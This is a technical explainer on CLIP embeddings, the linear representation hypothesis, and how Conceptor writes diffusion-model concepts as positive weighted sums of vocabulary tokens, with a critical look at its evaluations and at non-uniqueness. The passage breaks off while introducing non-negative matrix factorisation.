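# Writing Concepts as Positive Sums of Words in CLIP, and the Linear Representation Hypothesis

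## Tokens, embeddings and the linear representation hypothesis

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its caption would produce similar lists. Developers have since built CLIP into image search, image classifiers and text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

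CLIP's embeddings are lists of numbers that are hard to interpret, because no single number has an agreed meaning. One way to explain an embedding is to rewrite it as a weighted sum of the embeddings of ordinary words. For example, a beach scene might be a large amount of "sand" plus a smaller amount of "sea". Several such methods allow only weights of zero or more. Whether such a sum explains anything about CLIP depends on how its networks store concepts. The most common assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly that models store concepts as directions or sums of directions.

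### Vectors and similarity

A vector is a fixed-length list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), it is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. Both arrows have length √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two lengths, which gives 24/25 = 0.96.

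Doubling *a* to (6, 8) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on the angle between the arrows. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to *a*, so their cosine is 0, and (−3, −4) points in the opposite direction to *a*, so their cosine is −1. An embedding is a vector that a network assigns to an input. CLIP's embeddings have 512 or more entries instead of two, but their dot products and cosines work the same way.

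### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first had a network predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

A batch holds 32,768 pairs. A matrix maps each encoder's output into the joint space, where CLIP compares text with images, and the program scales every vector there to length 1, so that a dot product is the same thing as a cosine. This gives a square table of cosines between all images and all captions, with the true pairs on the diagonal. For image $i$, the model assigns caption $j$ the probability

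$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,s \cos(I_i, T_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\,s \cos(I_i, T_k)}}$$

where $I$ and $T$ are image and text vectors and $s$ is a scale factor that training adjusts, up to a cap of 100. The loss for the image is $-\log p(i \mid i)$, which is small when the right caption gets most of the probability. The same calculation runs from each caption to all the images, and training changes both encoders so as to lower the average of the two losses. Small differences in cosine count for a lot here. With $s$ at its cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the probability ($e^{10}$).

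The formula contains only cosines, so a vector's length in the joint space doesn't affect the loss. The loss depends only on how these cosines compare, so the right caption has to score higher than the wrong ones, but its vector doesn't have to coincide with the image's. In trained CLIP models, image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space.

### From prompt to vector

CLIP's tokenizer converts a prompt such as "a photo of a crane" to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its method, byte pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur side by side, so common words become one token and rare words several. Radford and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 49,408 in their list of hyperparameters and as 49,152 in their main text. The vocabulary includes more than dictionary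 words. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the video game Fortnite has its own token. The tokenizer also adds a start token before the prompt and an end token after it.

Each token is an index into a table, and the row at that index is its token embedding. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so "crane" gets the same embedding whether the prompt is about a building site or a marsh.

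The next stage, a transformer with 12 layers, adds context to each position's vector. Each layer begins with self-attention. For a given position in the prompt, the layer takes dot products between a vector computed from that position and vectors computed from the positions it may attend to, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix in information from those positions. A small non-linear network then processes each position separately. CLIP masks the attention so that a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The end token is therefore the first position whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. CLIP takes that vector from the last layer, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain the prompt's single vector in the joint space.

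Vector sizes vary with the model. In the model names below, RN stands for ResNet and ViT for Vision Transformer, two types of image encoder.

| CLIP model | Entries per token embedding and per encoder output | Entries per joint-space vector |
|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 512 | 1,024 |
| RN101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 | 512 | 512 |
| RN50x4 | 640 | 640 |
| RN50x16, ViT-L/14 | 768 | 768 |
| RN50x64 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

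### Three spaces that are easy to confuse

A prompt has vectors in three places. The token-embedding table holds one fixed vector per vocabulary item. The encoder's output holds one vector per position, after the encoder's layers have mixed information between positions. For Stable Diffusion, this output is a matrix of 77 rows. *DECOR* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides them into rows for the words of the prompt and rows for the padding that fills the remaining positions. The joint space holds one vector for the whole prompt, and it is the only one of the three where CLIP's training aligns text with images.

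In ViT-L/14 all three kinds of vector have 768 entries, so we can compute a cosine between any two of them, but the result may not mean anything. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that vectors from different points in a network can have the same number of entries and still need an explicit map between them before a comparison makes sense.

Stable Diffusion takes its text input from the encoder's output, not from the joint space. It generates an image by starting from noise and removing some of it at each step. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced for this purpose. Cross-attention resembles self-attention, except that image positions draw on text positions. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*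 (2026) describes its output as linear combinations of matrix-transformed text vectors, with weights that depend on how well image features and text vectors match. Later versions differ in detail. For example, the successor presented in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) adds a second text encoder.

When word vectors are added, it matters what later steps do to the sum. Multiplying by a matrix $W$ preserves it: $W(u + v) = Wu + Wv$. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (Ding, Ding et al., 2023) describes CLIP as mapping the end token's output vector into the joint space using only a matrix. The paper approximately inverts that matrix to turn an image's vector into a prompt vector. Cross-attention also starts by applying matrices to its inputs, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) removes concepts from image generators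 by editing matrices of this kind.

Twelve layers of attention and non-linear networks, rather than such a matrix, lie between the token table and the encoder's output. These layers do not preserve sums. Even a rule as simple as replacing negative numbers with zero fails to do so. Applying it to 3 and −2 separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applying it to their sum gives 1.

Pseudo-tokens are constructed vectors that stand in a prompt as if they were ordinary token embeddings. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) used them to teach an image generator new objects from three to five photographs, though that generator used a BERT text encoder, not CLIP's. Conceptor, the method of Chefer and colleagues, builds its pseudo-token as a positive sum of token embeddings, which then passes through the whole CLIP text encoder. If a pseudo-token is 0.6 "cat" plus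 0.4 "dog", those are the weights at the encoder's input, and Stable Diffusion doesn't necessarily receive a 60:40 mixture of what the two words would have produced.

### Positive sums, sparsity and cones

The vectors available to a decomposition form its *dictionary*. Each of these vectors is an *atom*, and the list of their weights is the *code*. A *non-negative combination* is a weighted sum in which every weight is zero or positive. For example, Radford and colleagues averaged the text vectors of 80 prompts to get a single vector for each image class, giving each prompt a weight of 1/80.

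The non-negative combinations of a set of atoms form a *cone*. With the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cone is the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. The vector (2, 1) lies inside it because it is the sum of the two atoms. The vector (0, 1) lies outside because reaching it requires subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1). If negative weights were allowed, combinations of these two atoms would cover the whole plane. In general, a cone fills the whole space only if every plane through the origin has atoms on both sides.

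A code is *sparse* if few of its weights are non-zero. A decomposition needs some restriction of this kind to be informative. A table of 49,408 token embeddings with 512 entries each has far more atoms than dimensions, so if 512 of the embeddings are linearly independent, signed weights can rebuild any vector exactly in infinitely many ways. With non-negative weights, limiting each sum to at most *K* atoms also reduces the set of reachable vectors from one large cone to a collection of thin cones, each with *K* atoms along its edges.

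### The linear representation hypothesis in three forms

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues stated it this way in 2022, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's popularity in machine learning to them. Activations are the vectors that a network computes on the way from input to output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature as an internal representation that unifies many manifestations of one thing, so that "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of an orange bridge both activate the same feature.

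That definition doesn't specify what the direction is supposed to do. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and three of them come up often.

In the oldest, a concept is a constant difference between vectors. The evidence would come from counterfactual pairs, meaning two words or texts that differ in one concept only:

$$h(\text{queen}) - h(\text{king}) \approx h(\text{woman}) - h(\text{man}) \approx v$$

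If this holds for gender in general, adding $v$ to the vector of any male word should give a vector close to that of its female counterpart. The idea goes back to work on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013.

The readout form of the hypothesis is that a linear function can recover the concept. That means some vector $w$ and number $b$ exist for which the value $w \cdot h + b$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$. Researchers look for $w$ by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input.

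The additive form makes a claim about the activation as a whole, namely that it is a sum of concept vectors. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for the input $x$, each $a_i$ is the direction of one concept, and $z_i(x)$ is the amount of that concept in the input. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", whose vector would contain some amount of tennis, of each player, of a championship match, of England, and so on. The number of concepts $M$ may far exceed the number of dimensions, but only a few, at most $K$, apply to any one input. Peng and colleagues also require the amounts to be non-negative. The version that Yao and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues has the same sum, plus a constant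 vector, but does not restrict the signs of the amounts.

With more concepts than dimensions, two different codes could produce the same vector. Peng and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, the directions satisfy $\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every code $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The limit is $2K$ because subtracting one $K$-sparse code from another can leave up to $2K$ non-zero entries. The condition therefore keeps the vectors of any two $K$-sparse codes at least $\gamma$ times as far apart as the codes themselves.

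The three forms are not interchangeable, as a small example shows. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "cat" and (1, 1) the direction for "outdoors". An input with $x$ units of cat and $y$ units of outdoors then has the activation $(x + y,\ y)$. Adding (1, 0) to this activation increases the amount of cat, but the dot product with (1, 0) is $x + y$, which mixes the two concepts. To get $x$ alone, one takes the dot product with (1, −1), which points in a different direction and has a negative entry, even though neither the concept vectors nor the amounts contain negative numbers. The difference grows when concepts outnumber dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, treats "features are represented linearly" and "features can be accessed linearly" as separate assumptions, and finds a quantitative gap between what linear and non-linear decoding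 can achieve.

The forms of the hypothesis also leave open how many concepts they cover. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute, and they doubt that it counts as a hypothesis unless a study specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data.

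The methods that write CLIP concepts as sums of words rely on the additive form, but they use word or token vectors chosen in advance as the columns of $A$, whereas in Peng and colleagues' formulation the columns are unknown directions to be discovered. The methods therefore require a stronger assumption than the hypothesis, because even if every CLIP vector were a sparse, positive sum of concept directions, those directions might not correspond to English words. And a sum that works in the joint space would not show that concepts add up in the token table, since the text encoder lies between the two.

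## How Conceptor writes a concept as a weighted sum of vocabulary tokens

Conceptor is a method for finding what an image generator associates with a prompt such as "a president". Chefer and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It outputs 50 vocabulary tokens, each with a weight of zero or more. Their weighted sum is called the pseudo-token. If the pseudo-token replaces the original word in a prompt, the generator should produce much the same pictures.

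Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latest version at the time. Its text encoder comes from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on public data, and its token embeddings have 1,024 entries.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of an image. An autoencoder, which is a pair of networks that compress images and restore them, turns the image into a smaller array of numbers $z$. Training adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to this array:

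$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The step number $t$ determines how much noise there is. At $\alpha_t = 1$ the array is clean, at $\alpha_t = 0$ it is pure noise, and at $\alpha_t = 0.64$ it is $0.8z + 0.6\varepsilon$. A network called a U-Net receives the noisy array, the step number and the encoded prompt $C(P)$, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise samples and steps:

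$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C(P)) \rVert^2$$

During generation, the U-Net's predictions determine what noise the program removes at each step, and the autoencoder restores the final result to full size.

When noise covers most of an image, many pictures would fit what is still visible, and the prompt narrows them down. A prompt that suits the image therefore lowers the prediction error, so we can also use the error to score text vectors. If we freeze all the networks and change only a vector in the prompt, a lower error on a set of images means that the vector suits those images better.

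Textual inversion, the method that Gal and colleagues used to teach a generator new objects, looks for the vector with the best score. It places a vector $v$ in neutral prompts such as "A photo of $v$" and adjusts $v$ alone:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C(v)) \rVert^2$$

The search starts from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture", and runs for 5,000 steps with no restriction on $v$. The resulting $v$ can capture details that human captions tend to miss, such as the colour pattern on a particular teapot, but it is a list of numbers that nobody can read. Conceptor uses the same score but restricts $v$ to positive sums of vocabulary items.

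### From 100 images to 50 weighted tokens

Chefer and colleagues begin by using Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images from a prompt for the concept, such as "a photo of a president". They train on these images and no outside photographs, so the training data reflects how Stable Diffusion depicts presidents.

Conceptor next cuts the vocabulary from roughly 50,000 tokens to the 5,000 with the highest CLIP similarity to the mean of the training images. This removes most punctuation marks and other meaningless tokens, though the Conceptor paper calls the filter "fairly coarse" and notes that some remain. The filter also means that a word can appear in the explanation only if it ranks in roughly the top tenth of the vocabulary by this similarity.

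A small network then gives each remaining token embedding $w$ a weight:

$$f(w) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 w)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices learned in training. Because the last operation is a ReLU, no weight can be negative. Chefer and colleagues state this constraint without arguing for it, but they do argue for using a network instead of training thousands of unrelated weights. The network computes every weight from the token's embedding, so it can use the fact that related words have related embeddings.

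The weighted sum over all the remaining tokens is the full pseudo-token:

$$w_{\text{full}} = \sum_i f(w_i)\,w_i$$

During training, the prompt "a photo of a $w_{\text{full}}$" goes through the text encoder, and the U-Net uses the result to predict the noise in the training images. The explanation, however, should be short. So there is a second vector, $w_{\text{top}}$, which contains only the 50 tokens with the largest weights, and the loss has a second term that keeps the two vectors close:

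$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\big(1 - \cos(w_{\text{top}}, w_{\text{full}})\big)$$

Training lasts for at most 500 steps, with six images per step. Every 50 steps, the program generates images for 20 validation cases. After training, it keeps the version whose images have the highest CLIP similarity to the concept images.

Chefer and colleagues call the second term a sparsity loss, but it measures how closely the sum of the top 50 tokens matches the full sum in direction, not how many weights are non-zero. If the top 50 tokens add up to (1, 1) and all the others to (2, 2), the full sum is (3, 3). The cosine is then 1 and the penalty is zero, although two thirds of the vector's length come from tokens that the explanation leaves out. The final list is short because it is cut to 50 tokens, and the cosine term makes that cut less harmful.

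### Why a positive sum is not unique

A plane is enough to show how much work the positivity constraint does. Take three tokens with invented labels:

- $w_1 = (1, 0)$, "horse"
- $w_2 = (0, 1)$, "stripes"
- $w_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, "zebra"

The target (1.2, 1.6) equals $2w_3$, or "two units of zebra". It also equals $1.2w_1 + 1.6w_2$, or "some horse and some stripes". Any weighted average of the two works as well, such as half of each, $w_3 + 0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$, so this vector has infinitely many positive codes. These codes are different explanations of the model's behaviour, but running the model can't settle the choice between them, because the encoder receives the same vector and produces the same output in every case.

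Now take the target (1, −0.5). None of the three tokens has a negative second entry, so no positive sum of them can reach it. Add a fourth token, $w_4 = (-1, -1)$, with the label "invoice". Then

$$1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_4 = (1.5 - 0.5,\ -0.5) = (1, -0.5)$$

The explanation is now "horse plus invoice", although the target has nothing to do with invoices. The "invoice" token appears because $w_4 = -(w_1 + w_2)$, so adding it is the same as subtracting "horse" and "stripes". With $w_4$ in the dictionary, the cone fills the whole plane, so we can reach every target. Each target also has infinitely many codes, because $w_1 + w_2 + w_4 = 0$ and we can add equal amounts of these three tokens to any code without changing the sum.

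The same holds in higher dimensions. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, a vector can have a unique positive code only if some direction has a positive dot product with every atom. This means that all atoms lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a unique code. The tokens $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ meet it, with (1, 1) as the direction, but the target (1.2, 1.6) still has many positive codes.

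Five thousand vectors with random directions in 1,024 dimensions would almost certainly surround the origin. Trained embeddings are not random, though, and they could all lie on one side of the origin if they shared a large common component. Chefer and colleagues don't report whether their vocabulary's embeddings surround the origin. If the embeddings do, requiring positive weights doesn't by itself rule out any pseudo-token, and a positive weight doesn't guarantee that the token's meaning is present in the concept.

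Some other criterion has to select the answer. In the example, using the fewest tokens and minimising the total weight both select $2w_3$. The total weight is 2 for "zebra" and 2.8 for "horse" and "stripes" together. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) gives an exact condition under which only one positive code has the smallest total weight. Conceptor's loss contains neither criterion. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations give the same pseudo-token and credit the weight network and the sparsity loss with making the results stable.

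Positivity matters more after the vocabulary is cut to 50 tokens. If the 50 embeddings are linearly independent, each vector in their span has exactly one set of weights, and requiring positive weights allows only one of the $2^{50}$ possible sign patterns. The choice of which 50 tokens to use remains ambiguous.

### How closely the sums reproduce the images

The test set has 188 concepts. Chefer and colleagues took 100 at random from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and added 30 elaborate prompts such as "impression of Japanese serenity", 28 professions, 10 emotions, 10 actions and the 10 classes of a standard image dataset. For each concept they generated 100 images with the original prompt and 100 with the pseudo-token, starting from the same random noise.

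The Conceptor paper compares the method with six baselines. PEZ searches for a prompt made of actual tokens that reproduces the concept's images. Two baselines use the captioning model BLIP-2. One writes a single caption for the concept, and the other captions each image and sums the tokens of all the captions, weighted by their frequency. The remaining three (principal component analysis, k-means clustering and non-negative matrix factorisation) split the U-Net's activations into 50 components and produce no words.

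The table gives the averages. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the features of a vision network. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images. Lower is better for both.

| Method | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | FID, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, weighted tokens | 66.3 | 0.60 | 46.6 |
| BLIP-2, one caption | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
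| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| k-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| Principal component analysis | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |

An FID of 9.8 is close to the best one could expect, since the training and test images, which both come from the original prompts, have an FID of 7.1 between them. The CLIP similarity is weaker evidence because it is also used to choose which version of the weight network to keep. LPIPS and FID are not used in training, and they give the same ranking at the top.

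The method in the first row of the table also uses a positive sum of token embeddings, but it has the worst scores. Conceptor's results therefore depend on how it finds the weights, not just on the form of the sum.

Chefer and colleagues ran their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, on only the 28 professions. The FID scores are so much higher here because each is an average of scores computed on single concepts, with 100 images per concept.

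| Variant | CLIP similarity | FID per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.0 | 108.0 |
| A separate weight for each token, no network | 78.0 | 142.9 |
| No sparsity loss | 80.3 | 146.4 |
| 10 tokens | 82.9 | 129.4 |
| 100 tokens | 85.6 | 114.4 |
| The 50 tokens most similar to the images in CLIP | 80.1 | 130.9 |

Removing the network makes the results much worse, even though separate weights can express every sum the network can, and many more. The network must therefore help by making good sums easier to find. Xu, Hao and Han (2024) had the same problem with *CusConcept*, a similar method for single photographs. When they trained the weights directly, the resulting images contained almost nothing of the target.

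The last row of the table doesn't show what would change with the full vocabulary. Chefer and colleagues present it as a test of the vocabulary filter, but that variant uses the 50 most similar tokens, whereas the filter keeps 5,000. They also report no variant with negative weights, which would only require removing the final ReLU, so we don't know whether signed sums would reproduce the images better or whether their lists would be harder to read. The experiments support positive sums as a workable choice, but they don't show whether restricting the weights to positive values contributes anything.

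To check stability, Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure with two new training sets and new random starting points, then counted how many tokens each new list shared with the original.

| Tokens compared | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 80% | 72% |
| Top 25 | 71% | 64% |
| All 50 | 58% | 51% |

This overlap is far above chance, since two random selections of 50 from the same 5,000 tokens would share half a token on average. The main text describes these shares as preserved across all three training sets, but each number is the average of two pairwise comparisons. For concrete concepts, if each comparison shares eight of ten tokens, all three lists could share anywhere from six to eight. The lower part of a list is much less reliable than the top, and about 40 to 50 percent of the 50 tokens change from run to run. These changes matter less for the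 images, because the tokens at the bottom have small weights, but they matter for anyone interpreting a single word.

In the user study, participants saw six images of a concept and three descriptions, and chose the description that best captured all the features in the images. Across 160 responses covering eight concepts, they chose Conceptor's words 70% of the time, the BLIP-2 caption 26.9% and PEZ 3.1%. A list of many words has an advantage over one short caption on this question. The study also measures whether the words suit the pictures, not whether Stable Diffusion relies on them.

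### Presidents, cranes and snakes

For "president", the list includes Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon, Lincoln, Clinton and Washington. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the model represents some concepts through well-known examples and that its presidents are blends of real ones. They support this by removing names from the sum. Removing "Trump" for one image makes the man in it resemble Obama, and when all the names are removed, the images no longer match the originals well.

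This experiment is better evidence than the list alone because it shows that the names affect the image. It doesn't fully establish that Stable Diffusion uses the names when the prompt says only "president", because it removes them from the pseudo-token, and they were never in the original prompt. The weight network may also make the list look more uniform than it should. If the names of presidents have similar embeddings, a network that gives "Obama" a high weight will tend to give "Nixon" and "Clinton" high weights too.

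The finding for "president" also holds in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder. Its list contains "potus", "barackobama", "nixon", "jefferson" and "roosevelt". The result for "painter" is less consistent. In version 2.1, the list begins with Monet and Picasso, and 67 of 100 images of painters depend on at least one famous artist's name. The ten words that Chefer and colleagues print for version 1.4 include "painting", "watercolor", "sketch" and "studio", but no artists.

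"Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and Conceptor's list of tokens for it contains "stork". The generator usually draws only a machine. Lowering the weight of "stork" changes the machine's structure, so the bird seems to contribute to the shape even when no bird is visible. Chefer and colleagues describe one of these machines as having the shape of a bird's head. For "big apple", the generator draws both meanings side by side, a fruit and a city.

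The "snake" example comes from a procedure for single images. Starting from the 50 tokens, the program removes one, generates the image again from the same noise, and compares the result with the original. If their CLIP similarity is above 95, the token stays out. The program repeats this until it can't remove any more tokens. One snake image needs only "gecko" and "twisted". Another needs "gecko" and "hose", and Chefer and colleagues attribute the body to the hose and the head and skin to the gecko. A camel image needs "cashmere", which matches the camel's coat.

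These pairs suggest that the generator groups things by appearance as well as by meaning. A weakness of the procedure is that if two tokens can stand in for each other, the program drops whichever it tests first and attributes the whole effect to the other. For example, it may have kept "gecko" where "lizard" would have worked just as well.

Conceptor can also reveal social biases. The list for "secretary" includes "girl" and "ladies", and the list for "journalist" includes "refugee" and "jews", although the second connection is not visible in the images. Chefer and colleagues reduced the weights of such words for a few concepts and obtained more balanced images. However, they print the words without their weights, and the lower half of a list changes considerably between runs, so it would be better to see such a word in several runs before drawing conclusions about the model.

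The choice of loss also affects which words Conceptor selects. Chefer and colleagues replaced the denoising loss with CLIP similarity between the original and predicted images, and concluded that the method is insensitive to the choice. For "painter", Monet and Picasso appear with both losses. For "bird", however, "finch" is the only printed word that the two losses share. The other words include "teal", "beak", "brown", "dove" and "quail" with the denoising loss, and "kingfisher", "bluebird", "starling" and "magpie" with the CLIP loss.

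### What the pseudo-token leaves out

Chefer and colleagues also used the 188 concepts to compare Conceptor with textual inversion. They added fresh noise to test images and measured how well the U-Net predicted that noise with each of three vectors in the prompt. Textual inversion's unrestricted vector gave the lowest error, followed by Conceptor's pseudo-token and then the concept's own word.

The unrestricted vector predictably does best, since it can equal any positive sum as well as vectors that no positive sum can match. The gap means that the 50 words miss something that helps to denoise the images. A one-word concept can be written exactly, without training, as one unit of the word itself. Conceptor arrives at a different vector because it is trained to denoise the images, and other vectors do this better than the word used to generate them. Chefer and colleagues explain that each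 image came from a particular noise sample, and that the word has no special advantage once the noise is different. The list for "president" therefore contains the vocabulary tokens that help to denoise pictures of presidents, and is not a breakdown of the word's embedding.

They also applied both methods to photographs of objects that the model did not know. As the objects became stranger, from a dog to a plush sloth to a monster doll, both methods produced worse images. Conceptor's words still made sense. For the monster, they included "woolly", "Elmo", "crab" and "shrimp", which fit its fur and odd limbs. A list can therefore be easy to read even when the images it produces are poor, so sensible words are not enough to show that the list is faithful.

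Unrestricted vectors are also often too long. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found that their lengths often exceed 20, while those of ordinary token embeddings are around 0.4. A prompt such as "A painting of ⟨dog⟩ wearing a santa hat" may then produce the dog without the hat. The length matters because the encoder adds a position vector $p$ to the embedding $mv$, where $m$ is the embedding's length and $v$ its direction, and normalises the sum before each attention step. If $m$ is very large, $mv + p$ is almost the same as $mv$, and the token's position information is lost. Each layer then adds an update of limited size, which hardly turns such a long vector. Kim and colleagues measured an average turn of 21 degrees per layer for unrestricted tokens and 34 degrees for tokens kept at a normal length.

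They also found that a token embedding's direction carries most of its meaning. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by cosine are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg", while the nearest by ordinary distance are an invisible control character and fragments such as "altrin". This gives some support to Conceptor's use of cosine in its sparsity loss. But a positive sum can also become very long if its weights are large, and nothing in Conceptor's loss limits them. Chefer and colleagues don't report the lengths of their pseudo-tokens, so it isn't clear how much restricting them to vocabulary items prevents the same problem.

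Another limit is that a token's effect depends on the other tokens in the sum. In the sum for "bridge", the token "link" adds a solid connection between the two sides, but in a prompt of its own it produces Link, the hero of a series of video games. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and see it as an advantage, because it allows single tokens to express complex ideas together. But it also makes the list of tokens and weights harder to interpret, since a reader can only find out which meaning of "link" applies by changing its weight and looking at the images.

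It also counts against reading the sums as support for the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis. If each token made a fixed contribution, "link" would add the same thing everywhere. Conceptor's success also doesn't show that the text encoder preserves sums. Training adjusts the weights according to the error in the U-Net's output, so it can find a useful input no matter how the encoder transforms it. Textual inversion also succeeds by training its input this way, and it doesn't use a sum.

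Raising or lowering the weight of "abstract" in the sum for "sculpture" makes the sculpture more or less abstract, and changing the weights of "nerdy" and "stork" has similarly gradual effects. This supports the more modest claim that, near a given pseudo-token, some token directions correspond to recognisable changes in the image. Chefer and colleagues show this for selected examples and don't say how often it fails.

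### Later work and newer text encoders

*CusConcept* applies much the same construction to a single photograph. A user names aspects such as "age" or "colour", and GPT-4 supplies words for each. A network then weights the token embeddings, and the highest-ranking ones go into a sum, with a separate sum for the object itself. Xu and colleagues don't state whether the weights can be negative. Unlike Conceptor, they had correct answers to compare with. They took 56 photographs with labels such as "young woman" and checked which label was closest to each sum. The closest label was correct in 41% of cases for the attribute, out of 440 candidates, and in 21% for the object, out of 541. That is much better than guessing, but the closest label was still usually different from the one a human annotator chose.

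In a second stage, Xu and colleagues used the sums as starting points for unrestricted training. Similarity to the original photograph rose from 0.662 to 0.701. As with Conceptor, an unrestricted vector gives better images than one that must be a sum of vocabulary tokens.

Both methods belong to the Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 generation, in which a single CLIP encoder supplies all the text information. According to *Padding Tone* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP text encoders with T5, a language model from Google, and the newer FLUX image generator uses T5 with one CLIP encoder. The two kinds of encoder don't contribute equally. FLUX takes its text tokens only from T5. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes classifiers that use text vectors inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 to predict whether an object in the prompt is missing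 from the image. The classifiers did well on vectors that came from T5, with more than 77% accuracy at the 100 positions selected for further analysis, but their accuracy was low on almost all the vectors that came from CLIP.

A positive sum of CLIP tokens could therefore explain only part of what a prompt does in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and probably the smaller part. T5 has its own token table, and one could in principle train the same kind of weight network on it, but no published version of Conceptor seems to do so.

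## Where the preference for positive weights comes from

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for ruling out negative weights, whereas Chefer and colleagues gave none. The SpLiCE method writes CLIP's image embeddings as positive sums of words. Bhalla and colleagues want a decomposition to name what an image contains, and they doubt that a negative amount of a concept always means something. They also quote an earlier paper on image classifiers, part of a line of work that goes back to a 1999 experiment with photographs of faces.

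### Faces as sums of parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller tables, which also have no negative entries. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied it to 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. Every photograph is one column of a matrix $V$ with 361 rows, and the method looks for

$$V \approx WH, \qquad W \geq 0,\quad H \geq 0$$

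Each of the 49 columns of $W$ is a small image, and each column of $H$ holds the 49 weights that rebuild one face. $W$ is therefore a dictionary, and the columns of $H$ are codes. Unlike Conceptor, NMF has to learn its atoms along with the weights.

Lee and Seung looked for the $W$ and $H$ that maximise

$$F = \sum_{i}\sum_{\mu}\big[V_{i\mu}\log (WH)_{i\mu} - (WH)_{i\mu}\big]$$

where $i$ is the pixel and $\mu$ the photograph. For a single pixel, the expression in brackets is largest when $(WH)_{i\mu}$ equals $V_{i\mu}$. The program starts from random non-negative numbers and repeats these updates, in which $a$ is the number of the atom:

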